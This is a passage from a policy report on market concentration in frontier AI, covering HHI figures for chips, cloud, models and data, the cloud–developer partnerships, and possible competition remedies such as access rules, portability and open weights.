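A structural remedy also needs supervision, but for a shorter time. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton was monitoring trustee for the airport sales and checked that each bidder had the money, skill and independence to run an airport. BAA completed its three sales within four years of the inquiry, whereas Open Banking Limited was still running its system in 2026, nine years after the CMA's order. Once they owned the airports, the buyers needed spare capacity to compete, and Gatwick had little.

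## How concentrated are the markets behind frontier AI?

An inquiry into frontier AI would have to measure each layer of the supply chain separately to find the bottleneck. The markets for chips, and for the machines and materials used to make them, are highly concentrated on almost any measure. Cloud computing is less concentrated. For AI models, measured concentration can change more than tenfold depending on what an authority counts.

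### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share, s₂ is the second firm's, and n is the number of firms. A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. One firm with 30% adds 900 points, while ten firms with 3% each add only 90 in total.

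*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports analysts' estimates of each company's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 together |
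| Total | 78 | 1,346 |

Many smaller companies share the other 22%. Twelve of them have about 1% each and add 12 points, and the rest add even less, so the full index is about 1,360. A market of about seven equal-sized firms would have the same score (10,000 divided by 1,360). The US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the worldwide cloud market is below their threshold, which was 2,500 until 2023.

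The economist Carl Shapiro has argued that concentration alone is an unreliable measure of market power, because a firm may have won more customers by being efficient. Measured concentration also depends on how an authority defines the market. In AI, the same company can look like one competitor among many under one definition and a near-monopolist under another.

### Three counts of AI models

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for frontier models in three ways.

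| What the index counts | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | 20 developers |
| Use on the OpenRouter platform, by provider | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 providers |
| Model releases, by the developer's country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 2 countries |

The count by developer treats every release alike, so a company that releases ten modest models weighs ten times as much as one that releases a single better model. The database behind the figure lists 164 frontier models for 2025, far more than the handful that lead at any time. A score of 490 therefore means that many organisations can train a good model, but not that a customer has 20 equally good suppliers.

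The country figure for 2026 rests on only 23 models, and a few releases could change it a lot, so the full year 2025 is a safer guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that year and American ones released 68, and those two shares alone give a country index of about 4,040. The index was 2,977 in 2023, so concentration by country has risen even without the partial figure for 2026. But competition authorities normally ask about firms, and two American companies can compete fiercely with each other. The country index is more useful for judging which governments could enforce a remedy.

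The usage figure comes closest to an ordinary market share. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many companies, and in July 2026 the largest provider handled 19% of the activity. No other provider reached 16%. But *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a review for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, cites research that found the platform carries only about 1% of the world's use of language models. OpenRouter also attracts people who want to switch between models, and its data leave out everyone who uses a chatbot through the developer's own app. The figure of 1,149 therefore probably understates how concentrated the whole market is.

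Revenue would be a better measure, but comparable figures are scarce. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 42% of the narrower market for models that write code and OpenAI had 21%. Those two shares alone give an index of 2,205, above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. An authority with the power to demand sales data could check whether the coding market is that concentrated and whether markets for other uses are too.

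### Chips

Many reports still state that Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI chips. The OECD's 2026 brief repeated that figure, dated to 2023, and Küsters and Kullas put the share at between 80% and 92%. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026) gives Nvidia about three-fifths of AI computing power. Most of the gap comes from a difference in what people count, not from a fall in Nvidia's share.

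Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives each company's chip shipments for the last quarter of 2025 as the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak speed.

| Chip designer | Shipments (thousand H100 equivalents) | Share of all five (%) | Share without Google and Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.5 | 89 |
| Google | 976 | 22 | – |
| AMD | 226 | 5 | 7 |
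| Amazon | 221 | 5 | – |
| Huawei | 132 | 3 | 4 |
| HHI | | About 4,800 | About 8,000 |

Google and Amazon have mostly installed their own chips in their own data centres and rented out access to them. If the market includes those chips, Nvidia has about two-thirds of it and the index is about 4,800, roughly what two equal firms would produce. Excluding them raises Nvidia's share to 89%, almost exactly the older figure.

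Both calculations are relevant, because a developer that wants to buy chips for its own data centre has few alternatives to Nvidia, while one that rents can also use Google's or Amazon's. An inquiry would have to decide whether renting a Google chip is a good substitute for buying an Nvidia one, and the answer depends heavily on software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, includes hundreds of tools that work closely with its chips, and most AI researchers have learned to use it. Küsters and Kullas report that moving away from it involves substantial re-engineering. A developer that has already done this work has more chips to choose from.

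Chip suppliers' market shares also vary by country. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic companies supplied more than half of the AI chips in China by July 2026. As the title indicates, Nvidia still led in chips for training the most capable models, which is the market that concerns frontier developers.

These shares are all estimates. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks chip sales, says in its methodology that most companies do not disclose how many chips they sell, so it often has to work backwards from revenue. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure, because a chip's real performance depends on its memory, its connections to other chips and the software it runs.

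### The industries that make chips possible

Concentration increases further up the supply chain. Nvidia designs chips but relies on other companies to make them. Akimitsu collected figures for several of the steps.

| Step | Leading suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms with 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with all of it | 4,174 |
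| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, all of it | 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 9,804 |

Akimitsu squares only the market shares of named suppliers, so the true concentration values must be the same or higher. Akimitsu argues that the debate about competition in AI focuses on models, the least concentrated layer, while foreign companies or states control the worst bottlenecks, beyond the reach of competition law. A merger authority cannot create a second maker of lithography machines. Governments use export controls and industrial subsidies instead.

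The paper also explains why these bottlenecks may do little harm through prices. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. If gallium made up a tenth of one percent of a chip's cost, for example, doubling its price would raise that cost by only about 0.1%. The main danger is a loss of supply, because a factory that can't get the metal can't make the chip at any price. In 2024, for example, China banned exports of gallium to the United States.

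The same formula leads to a different conclusion for Nvidia. Akimitsu notes that hardware makes up most of the cost of owning and running AI systems, so θ is large and high chip prices raise costs for everyone who uses AI. Competition authorities are used to this kind of harm. An inquiry would have more to investigate in AI chip sales than in lithography or gallium, even though the index is higher for those two.

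### Cloud companies and the ownership of compute

The three largest cloud companies have kept a steady share of a fast-growing market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives AWS, Microsoft and Google a combined 61% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Haranas, who uses the same analysts' data, gives them 61% again in 2026. The OECD's brief puts their share at 74% in 2023, but it takes that number from another source, so comparing it with the 61% for 2026 would wrongly suggest a sharp fall in concentration.

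Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud computing is the sum of the squares of the three leaders' shares in the third quarter of 2025 (29%, 20% and 13%). The same calculation for 2026 gives 1,293. The index fell mainly because AWS lost three percentage points, while Google gained three.

Two newcomers, SpaceX (which bought xAI in 2026) and Anthropic, joined the ten largest providers for the first time. The market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion in the quarter. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expects some to merge or disappear.

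Firms can hold stronger positions in particular regions than worldwide figures suggest. In the CMA's cloud investigation, even the lowest share estimates for Microsoft, AWS and Google give an index of 1,825 for infrastructure services in the UK and the European Economic Area.

Market shares in general cloud services are a poor guide to who owns AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing power of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most because of its own chips. Ownership of AI compute therefore became more concentrated while the three leading cloud providers' share of cloud sales barely changed.

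Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use to train and run their models. An authority would therefore need to know how much capacity is available to rent and on what terms. Meta's chips are part of the 71%, for instance, but other developers can rent them only if Meta offers them.

Building a rival supply is expensive and slow. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. Electricity is another obstacle. A new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu. Küsters and Kullas argue that only the largest companies can reliably secure enough power, which would make it harder for newcomers to enter even if chips became plentiful.

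### Data

Training data has no comparable index. Developers collect much of it free from the web and license the rest under contracts that are often confidential, so an authority has no list of sellers and their market shares. It could look at the price of access instead.

Küsters and Kullas warned in March 2024 that exclusive licences could keep newcomers out, and returned to the question in their 2026 review. By then, OpenAI had signed agreements with many large publishers, including the Associated Press, the *Financial Times* and Axel Springer. Its deal with News Corp was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to press reports. Amazon agreed to pay the *New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year. A frontier developer can pay such sums much more easily than a start-up can.

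Copyright claims have also raised the cost. In September 2025 Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. At that rate, a new company that licensed 100,000 books would pay $300 million before training a model. In November 2025 a Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing song lyrics and rejected the argument that the EU's data mining exceptions covered the copies in its models. If other European courts agree, developers may need more licences in Europe than in the United States.

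Google may have access to content that its rivals can't easily buy. According to Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters, the European Commission is investigating whether Google gives itself privileged access to publishers' content and to videos on YouTube, which it owns.

Other developments make exclusive data less important. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 600,000 artificially generated examples to improve its R1 model. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This depends more on well-designed exercises than on ever larger collections of text. A group of web publishers has started a standard for collective licences, so that developers would not have to negotiate with each site. It was unclear in January 2026 whether the leading developers would join. Küsters and Kullas concluded that data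 had become a somewhat greater concern since 2024, but was still a moderate one and much less pressing than compute.

### Evidence of rivalry among models

The OECD's best evidence of competition is about models. It counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% alongside this growth. The best-value models change every few months, which affects large technology companies as well as specialised developers.

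These figures measure entry and price better than they measure competition among the leading developers. Only eight of the 47 developers offered the best performance available at some price in April 2026. Prices could also have fallen because a few rich companies are selling below cost to win customers, as some start-ups and their investors have done in other industries. The OECD's price index cannot distinguish this from falling costs, but an inquiry could demand the company accounts needed to do so.

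Open-weight models put further pressure on the leaders. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt them. On some benchmarks, the performance gap between the best open-weight and closed models narrowed from 8% to 1.7% in one year, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. But Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter in 2025 and found that closed models still handled 80% of usage, although they cost six times as much on average and performed only modestly better. They estimated that customers could have saved $24.8 billion that year by choosing open models.

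That pattern has since changed. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of OpenRouter's activity and American developers' models about 33%, according to Akimitsu. The shift suggests that the customers who preferred closed models in 2025 were not locked in, at least if they already used a service that makes it easy to switch. A bank that has built its procedures around one model and tested it for its regulator may be much slower to move.

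The OECD nevertheless sees most of the risks to competition outside the model layer. It says partnerships with developers could give the leading chip and cloud companies a lasting advantage, and that high energy prices and tighter finance would hurt small companies more than those that own data centres. It also warns that cybersecurity worries could lead customers to buy AI and security products together from one large supplier. But it does not conclude that these risks have already harmed customers, and it says more analysis is needed to tell whether concentration creates a competition problem.

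### The deals between cloud companies and developers

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed official account of the ties between these layers. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It draws on documents the companies supplied up to September 2024. The table gives the sums companies and the press had made public.

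| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions", with no exact figure |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise linked to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had reportedly invested. FTC staff called this circular spending, since the cloud company gets much of its investment back as revenue. The arrangement also limits the investor's losses. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could rent the data centres to other customers or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. Competing cloud providers lose the chance to win a very large customer for years.

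In return, Amazon and Google received non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft received a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly capped at $92 billion. In some partnerships, the companies also shared revenue from the developer's sales. Internal documents showed that at least some of the companies had considered that the cloud partner might one day buy the developer outright.

Exclusivity varied from deal to deal. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only cloud provider since 2019 and built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI. At least one contract prevented the developer from releasing a new model before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or from selling a much better version directly to customers. These terms guarantee the cloud company the newest models but remove one way the developer could compete with it.

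The cloud companies also learned a lot about their partners' businesses. At least one could see its partner's revenue trends and customer numbers, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. All three develop AI models themselves, so they were receiving information about a competitor.

The developers also got scarce computing power at a discount, help from the cloud companies' engineers, and access to business customers who already used those clouds. Anthropic helped Amazon design its AI chips, which could reduce both companies' dependence on Nvidia. Without such deals, OpenAI and Anthropic might have lacked the means to challenge Google, which owns its data centres. Ending the deals could therefore make the model market more concentrated.

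FTC staff were more concerned about the effect on other developers. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not supply a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods, because a few large customers with steep discounts were using most of the capacity. The company thought the discounts encouraged those customers to hoard. A company that owns both data centres and part of an AI developer may also have a reason to limit the computing capacity it supplies to that developer's rivals. The staff described this as something to watch, and did not find that any company had done it.

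The staff did not judge whether the deals were legal, and they had no evidence from competitors or customers, which a full assessment would require. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman a few days later, voted to release the report but dissented in part. In his statement, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he stressed AI's promise for innovation, growth and workers' productivity.

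The contracts have also changed since then. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated theirs in April 2026, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic, which the FTC studied as a customer of cloud companies, now appears among the ten largest providers. An inquiry opened today would need to collect the contracts again.

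### What other authorities found, and with what powers

The CMA began a market review of foundation models in May 2023. In April 2024 it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that companies with power over chips, data or distribution could use these links to protect their positions as AI developed.

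The CMA then examined some of the partnerships under merger law. Those reviews and similar ones in the EU all ended in clearance without conditions, according to Malloch and colleagues. In March 2025, for example, the CMA closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI because it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI in practice. A cloud company can therefore have a large investment in a developer, an exclusive supply contract with it and detailed knowledge of its finances without the law treating the two as merged. A competition authority could examine such a relationship in a market inquiry without having to show control.

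| Authority | Subject | Year of publication | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, CMA | Foundation models | 2023 and 2024 | Voluntary review |
| France, Autorité de la concurrence | Generative AI; AI agents | 2024; 2026 | Advisory opinions |
| South Korea, Fair Trade Commission | Generative AI | 2024 | Policy report |
| United States, FTC | Cloud and AI partnerships | 2025 | Compulsory reports from companies |
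| Japan, Fair Trade Commission | Generative AI | 2025 | Fact-finding report |
| India, Competition Commission | AI and competition | 2025 | Market study |

None of these studies could have led directly to a binding order. The Indian study encouraged companies to audit their own AI systems for competition risks. The French authority's opinion on AI agents recommended that governments use existing laws, because new ones take too long to write when the technology changes so quickly.

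South Africa's inquiry into news and digital platforms is a partial exception. Its terms bind AI companies, but the authority set out to study the news business, not competition among AI developers.

Authorities have used other laws to impose binding measures that affect AI. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants while it investigates the company. In July it told Google to let rival assistants use the same Android features as Gemini, and to share search data with competing chatbots. Like the CMA's rules on Google's AI search summaries, these measures concern distribution or data. No authority has yet ordered a company to supply AI chips or cloud capacity to a rival developer.

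### Will the model market tip towards a few winners?

In a 2025 paper, the economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra made the best-known case that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for foundation models towards concentration. A developer pays most of the cost of a model before the model has any customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2024 that the cost of training one model would approach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Training a $5 billion model costs $10 per customer if it has 500 million customers, but $100 per customer if it has 50 million. A developer with more customers can therefore charge less, attract still more customers and put more money into its next model.

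Other advantages may add to this one. A service with many users collects more evidence of what people want, and Google's data advantage in search shows that this kind of lead can last. A developer with the best model can also use that model to speed up its own research. If AI systems take over more of that research, a lead of a few months could grow.

The evidence since 2023 mostly supports those who expect rivalry to last. In March 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4 led the rankings, Küsters and Kullas described a market in which the winner would take most of the business. By January 2026 they had changed their minds. Anthropic led in coding, Google was strong in tasks that involve images or very long documents, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral offered capable open-weight models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost only $5.6 million, though that figure excluded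 earlier research. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 had fallen more than 280-fold in two years.

Part of the disagreement is about which market to measure. Followers can catch up with last year's best model cheaply, so the market for ordinary tasks has many suppliers and falling prices. There are far fewer suppliers at the top. If customers with the hardest tasks would accept only OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the index for that market would be at least 3,333, the score for three equal firms. That is far above the American threshold, even if the three compete intensely and change places every few months. Akimitsu's 490 and a score of 3,333 or more could both be correct, because they would measure different markets.

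The main uncertainty about that smaller market's future is whether the cost of training keeps rising faster than the number of customers willing to pay for the best models. If it does, companies without huge revenues or rich partners will have to drop out, which Küsters and Kullas acknowledge could happen. If open-weight models stay close behind, the leaders will have only a short time to charge a high price for each new model, and a company that falls behind can return with a cheaper one. The turnover among the leaders so far doesn't settle the question, because it happened while investors were willing to finance many developers at once.

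An authority would have to make this forecast during an inquiry, which can last longer than the forecast stays accurate. Küsters and Kullas reversed their assessment of the model layer within 22 months, while the longest UK process can take 46. They suggest that the European Commission's competition department assess AI markets monthly, with part of the work automated.

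## Could an inquiry's remedies reduce concentration in compute, data and models?

A market inquiry can change how companies behave and, in some countries, what they own, but it cannot make training runs or data centres cheaper. The likely effect of remedies therefore depends on why a market is concentrated. An authority can order the leading companies to stop favouring their own businesses or tying up customers, if that is how they keep rivals out. But if they lead because almost nobody else can afford the hardware, it can only change the terms on which others use what the leaders have built.

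### Compute

The most direct order would make cloud companies rent AI chips to outside developers on the same terms they give their own model businesses or developers they have invested in. That would address foreclosure but would not add any chips. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips, its own model team wants 80,000 and three start-ups want 20,000 each. If the company serves its own team first, each start-up gets about 6,700. If it has to divide the chips in proportion to demand, each start-up gets about 14,300 and the company's team gets 57,100. The start-ups' computing power more than doubles, but the largest possible training run shrinks by 29%, and 14,300 chips may still be too few to train a frontier model.

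The order would also need a rule on volume discounts. Allowing them would let the biggest developers keep the best prices from cloud companies, but banning them would make OpenAI and Anthropic pay more, which could weaken Google's main challengers.

An inquiry could also stop a cloud company from being a developer's only supplier, or limit how much future spending a developer may promise, so that rival cloud companies could compete for its business. The CMA's cloud inquiry cleared ordinary discounts for committed spending, but AI deals need fresh evidence because the seller often owns part of the buyer and the sums run to billions of dollars. Cloud companies rely on spending promises when they decide to build a supercomputer for one customer, so they might build less if an order made these promises shorter.

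Making it easier to switch between clouds would mostly help customers other than frontier AI developers, such as banks and retailers. Besides caps on egress fees and common standards, the CMA considered requiring abstraction layers, software that lets a customer give the same instructions to several clouds. Google suggested that providers give 12 months' notice before they withdraw a service or change it materially. Anthropic already buys from both Amazon and Google. Its harder task is making its models run on different companies' chips, which cloud rules do not address.

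People in the industry disagree about whether switching needs orders. Kip Meek, who chaired the cloud inquiry, said the voluntary steps by AWS and Microsoft help to avoid the "unintended consequences of a remedy", according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, expects no real impact from arrangements outside the SMS framework, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Civo competes with both firms and would gain from tougher rules.

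The strongest order would separate cloud businesses from model businesses. It could require Amazon, Google and Microsoft to sell their stakes in developers, or require Google to split its cloud business from its AI laboratory. A cloud company with no financial interest in any developer has no reason to favour one. Selling an existing stake takes no money out of the developer, because a new investor buys it, but cloud companies might be less willing to invest again. Splitting Google would be more disruptive, because it designs its chips, data centres and models to work together. Neither remedy would increase the number of companies that own large data centres.

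### Data

An inquiry could ban exclusive licences, so that a developer that pays for a newspaper's archive cannot stop the publisher from selling it to rivals. The ban would not make the archive affordable to a start-up, and publishers might earn less, because a developer may pay extra to be the only buyer.

Orders to share search data go further. Article 6(11) of the DMA already makes a gatekeeper give rival search engines its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Article 6(10) gives businesses access to the data that they and their customers generate on a gatekeeper's platform. Tyagi (2025) argues in *Decoding Competition Concerns in Generative AI* that strict enforcement of both duties could help newcomers train models.

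Sharing data could give the whole industry more to work with, because Google still has its search records after it gives a rival a copy, whereas a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to others. The main obstacle is privacy. Searches can reveal illnesses, debts and plans, and removing the details that identify people also makes the records less useful. Chatbot conversations are even more sensitive, since they can include a company's unpublished work.

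It is also unclear how much the data would help. Tyagi reports that Google's older search algorithms needed more than a trillion examples to draw useful conclusions, while newer ones need about a billion. Even a modest sharing order might therefore be enough for a newcomer with equally good methods, but one with weaker methods would still be behind after receiving the data. An order to share search records also would not pay for other data that developers must license, such as books.

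### Fair access to models

Many companies build applications on another company's model. The model's owner often sells a competing application, as Anthropic does with its coding tool Claude Code, and so could gain by giving rivals a worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) sets out a formal model of this problem. "Inference" means running a trained model to answer requests.

In the model, one provider sells access to competing application makers and also runs its own application. It first sets the price of access and the quality of service, such as speed, reliability and limits on use. Rivals then decide whether to enter, and customers choose among the applications. The provider does best by serving its own application better than its rivals' when

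α × m × sᵤ × [(1 − sᵤ) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the provider's application gains by attracting customers, and the right side is the access revenue the provider loses when worse service drives rivals away. Besanson suggests ways to measure several of these quantities, and an authority could get the others from contracts and sales records.

| Symbol | Meaning | Evidence an inquiry could collect |
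|---|---|---|
| α | How much of an application's quality depends on the model service | Survey of application makers |
| m | The provider's profit margin on its own application | Company accounts |
| sᵤ and s | Market shares of the provider's application and of each rival | Sales records |
| p | Price that rivals pay for access | Contracts and invoices |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters | Numbers of active and departing application makers |
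| η | How strongly entry responds to quality | What application makers did after past changes in terms |
| q | Quality of service that rivals receive | Response times, errors and usage limits |

Suppose α is 0.75, the margin is 0.5, the provider's application has 30% of the market and each rival has 5%. The left side is then 0.084. If p is 0.15 and ρ, η and q are each 0.5, the right side is 0.075, so discrimination is profitable. If rivals could leave more easily, so that η were 0.8, the right side would be 0.12 and discrimination would be unprofitable.

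If an authority capped the price of access at 0.10 instead of 0.15, the right side would fall to 0.05, because the provider would lose less revenue with each rival that left. Its reason to discriminate would therefore grow, so an order on price needs a matching order on quality. Easier switching, by contrast, raises η and weakens the incentive without anyone having to monitor the service.

Besanson proposes testing for discrimination by sending identical requests through the provider's own product and through the interface that rivals use. Testers would send them at the same time of day for several months and compare the results. Some differences would not be discrimination, because the provider's own product may add instructions, stored answers or search tools. Outsiders cannot easily separate these effects from discrimination, but an authority that can demand server records could.

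In the worked example, 0.079 of the 0.084 comes from improving the provider's own application and less than 0.006 from making rivals' service worse. So even a real gap would not prove that the provider had degraded rivals' service. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, for instance, developers complained that the previous version had got worse. Anthropic denied deliberately diverting computing power. Besanson treats deliberate diversion as an untested hypothesis, since an ordinary shortage of capacity could have had the same effect.

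Besanson's model has only one provider, while businesses can choose among at least three large ones. Besanson accepts that software for routing requests between providers weakens the incentive. The paper's ranking of companies is also unreliable. It lists Google's quality gap as the largest, at 0.27, but the paper's own equation and values for Google produce a gap below 0.05 at any market share. The condition is still useful because it does not depend on that ranking.

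Besanson prefers rules on conduct to separation, because separation would remove the incentive but lose the savings from running both businesses together. The rules would require equal service within a tolerance, records of how an assistant chooses between its owner's tools and others, and fair terms for similar customers. A provider that reserves its best model for selected customers, including during a staged release, would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for wider release. Besanson suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 but does not derive it from the paper's model, so an inquiry would have to justify its own figure.

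### Portability and bundling

Companies usually customise a model on the developer's servers, and an inquiry could give them the right to take that work elsewhere. The adjustments are of little use without the original model, so in practice the right would cover training examples, instructions, test results and records of use. This would address switching costs, which come partly from developers' conduct and partly from the work of adapting to a different model. The CMA expects AI coding agents to make moving between clouds at least somewhat easier, and they could do the same for models.

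Limits on bundling would stop a company from selling its AI assistant only as part of software that customers already need. The CMA is considering how Microsoft bundles its products as part of the proposed designation, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026). But bundling does not guarantee success. Microsoft has 450 million paid seats for its office software, yet Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026, according to figures that Besanson cites. Microsoft also added Anthropic's Claude to Copilot. Even if an authority found that a supplier dominated office software, it would still have to show that the bundle was hurting rival assistants.

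### Open weights and the openness trap

An order to publish a model's weights would do the most to reduce concentration caused by high development costs, because it would give competitors a product that took billions of dollars to make. Each developer would then have to decide whether another model was worth paying for. The order could not be reversed once people had copied the files, and it would carry security risks. A milder order could require more documentation and better tools for adapting a model.

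Companies can respond to any of these orders by changing their prices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this response in a two-period economic model. In the first period, one developer sells access to its AI model to an application maker, which adapts it for its users. In the second, a rival offers another AI model. The first developer chooses a high or a low fee, and how much information and how many tools to publish.

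Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, but some of what it publishes also helps the application maker adapt the rival's. Experience works in the developer's favour, because the application maker learns skills that apply only to the model it has been using. The application maker stays if

k × Q ≥ openness

where Q is how much work it put into adaptation in the first period and k is how much that experience helps later. The developer has three sensible strategies:

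- If k is low, it publishes everything, charges the high fee and lets the customer go.
- If k is moderate, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that the customer stays.
- If k is high, it charges the low fee to build up use and experience, and can then publish more without losing the customer.

Under a rule that requires full openness, the developer cannot keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge the low fee. With the values in Xu and colleagues' main illustration and k at 0.26, the rule raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Adaptation work in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1. The rival's model is easier to adapt, so adaptation work rises in the second period, but only from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, which counts the profits of all three companies and the benefit to users, falls by about 3%, an outcome that Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

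The trap occurs only in a narrow range of k. With the same values, the model covers k from 0 to about 0.267. The rule changes nothing below 0.192, raises welfare between 0.192 and 0.257, and lowers it above 0.257. The trap can also disappear if the application maker's experience carries over to other models, which is the aim of a portability order. An inquiry seeking more openness could therefore reduce the danger by also ordering portability.

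Xu and colleagues also assume that only one company sells access in the first period. If an order required the developer to publish the weights and let anyone run the model commercially, cloud companies could offer it more cheaply, and the developer could not easily charge the high fee. The warning therefore applies mainly to partial openness, where the developer still controls the service. If the weights are fully published, the larger worry is who would pay to train the next model.

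### Could training be a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve all the customers more cheaply than two or more could. Electricity grids are the usual example, since a second set of cables would be wasteful. Training a model has a similar cost structure because the developer pays for it once, however many people use the model. If frontier AI were a natural monopoly, splitting the leading developer in two would either double training costs or end with one successor driving out the other. Access rules would avoid duplicate training by letting other companies use the leader's model on regulated terms.

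If three developers each spend $5 billion on similar models, $10 billion of that spending duplicates work. Spread over 500 million customers, the duplication costs $20 each for every generation of models. Competition justifies that cost if it brings each customer more than $20 in lower prices or better models over the same period. Nobody has measured that benefit. The large fall in AI prices since 2024 suggests it could exceed $20, although cheaper computing explains part of the fall.

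The leading developers' revenues also count against the argument for now. Besanson lists annualised revenue of $25 billion for OpenAI in February 2026 and an estimated $30 billion for Anthropic in March, including sales through cloud companies. Amodei predicted that training one model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Revenue also has to cover staff, failed experiments and the computers that answer customers' requests, so these figures do not show that either company makes a profit, but they suggest that the market can support more than one developer. That could change if training costs grew much faster than sales.

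Even if the argument were correct, access rules would work less well for models than for cables. A grid lasts for decades, so a regulator has time to work out a fair charge, but a model can be out of date before a consultation on its price closes. If the regulator sets the price too low, the developer has less reason to train a successor, and Besanson advises against cost-based prices because they would reduce innovation. Access rules would also increase the number of companies building on the leading model without adding companies that can replace it, so customers could be better off while the model market stayed just as concentrated.

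The natural-monopoly argument does not rule out every break-up. Data centres, like airports, are separate buildings, so a new owner could run some of them in competition with the seller, though at a higher average cost. Separating models from applications raises different issues. Xu and colleagues found that a merger between a developer and an application maker removes the fee between them and raises welfare when model-specific experience matters a lot. When it matters little, the merger can lower welfare by tying the application to one model. They also found that a merged company does less harm if it can still use a rival's model, so an order that keeps such access open may be a better choice than forced separation.

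### Timing

The longest UK route takes 46 months, but the OECD estimates that a place among the best-value models lasts only a few months. The table uses an assumed figure of four months.

| Route | Months | Leading positions that could come and go |
|---|---|---|
| UK market investigation alone, without an extension | 18 | 4 to 5 |
| Cloud inquiry, from reference to final decision | 22 | 5 to 6 |
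| Proposed single review, with its full extension | 30 | 7 to 8 |
| Longest present UK route | 46 | 11 to 12 |

An order aimed at the company that led when the inquiry opened would probably bind the wrong company. The CMA could instead bind every developer that meets set criteria, such as selling model access while competing with the customers who buy it. It could also require a new assessment with each major release, as Besanson recommends, but that would commit the CMA to permanent supervision.

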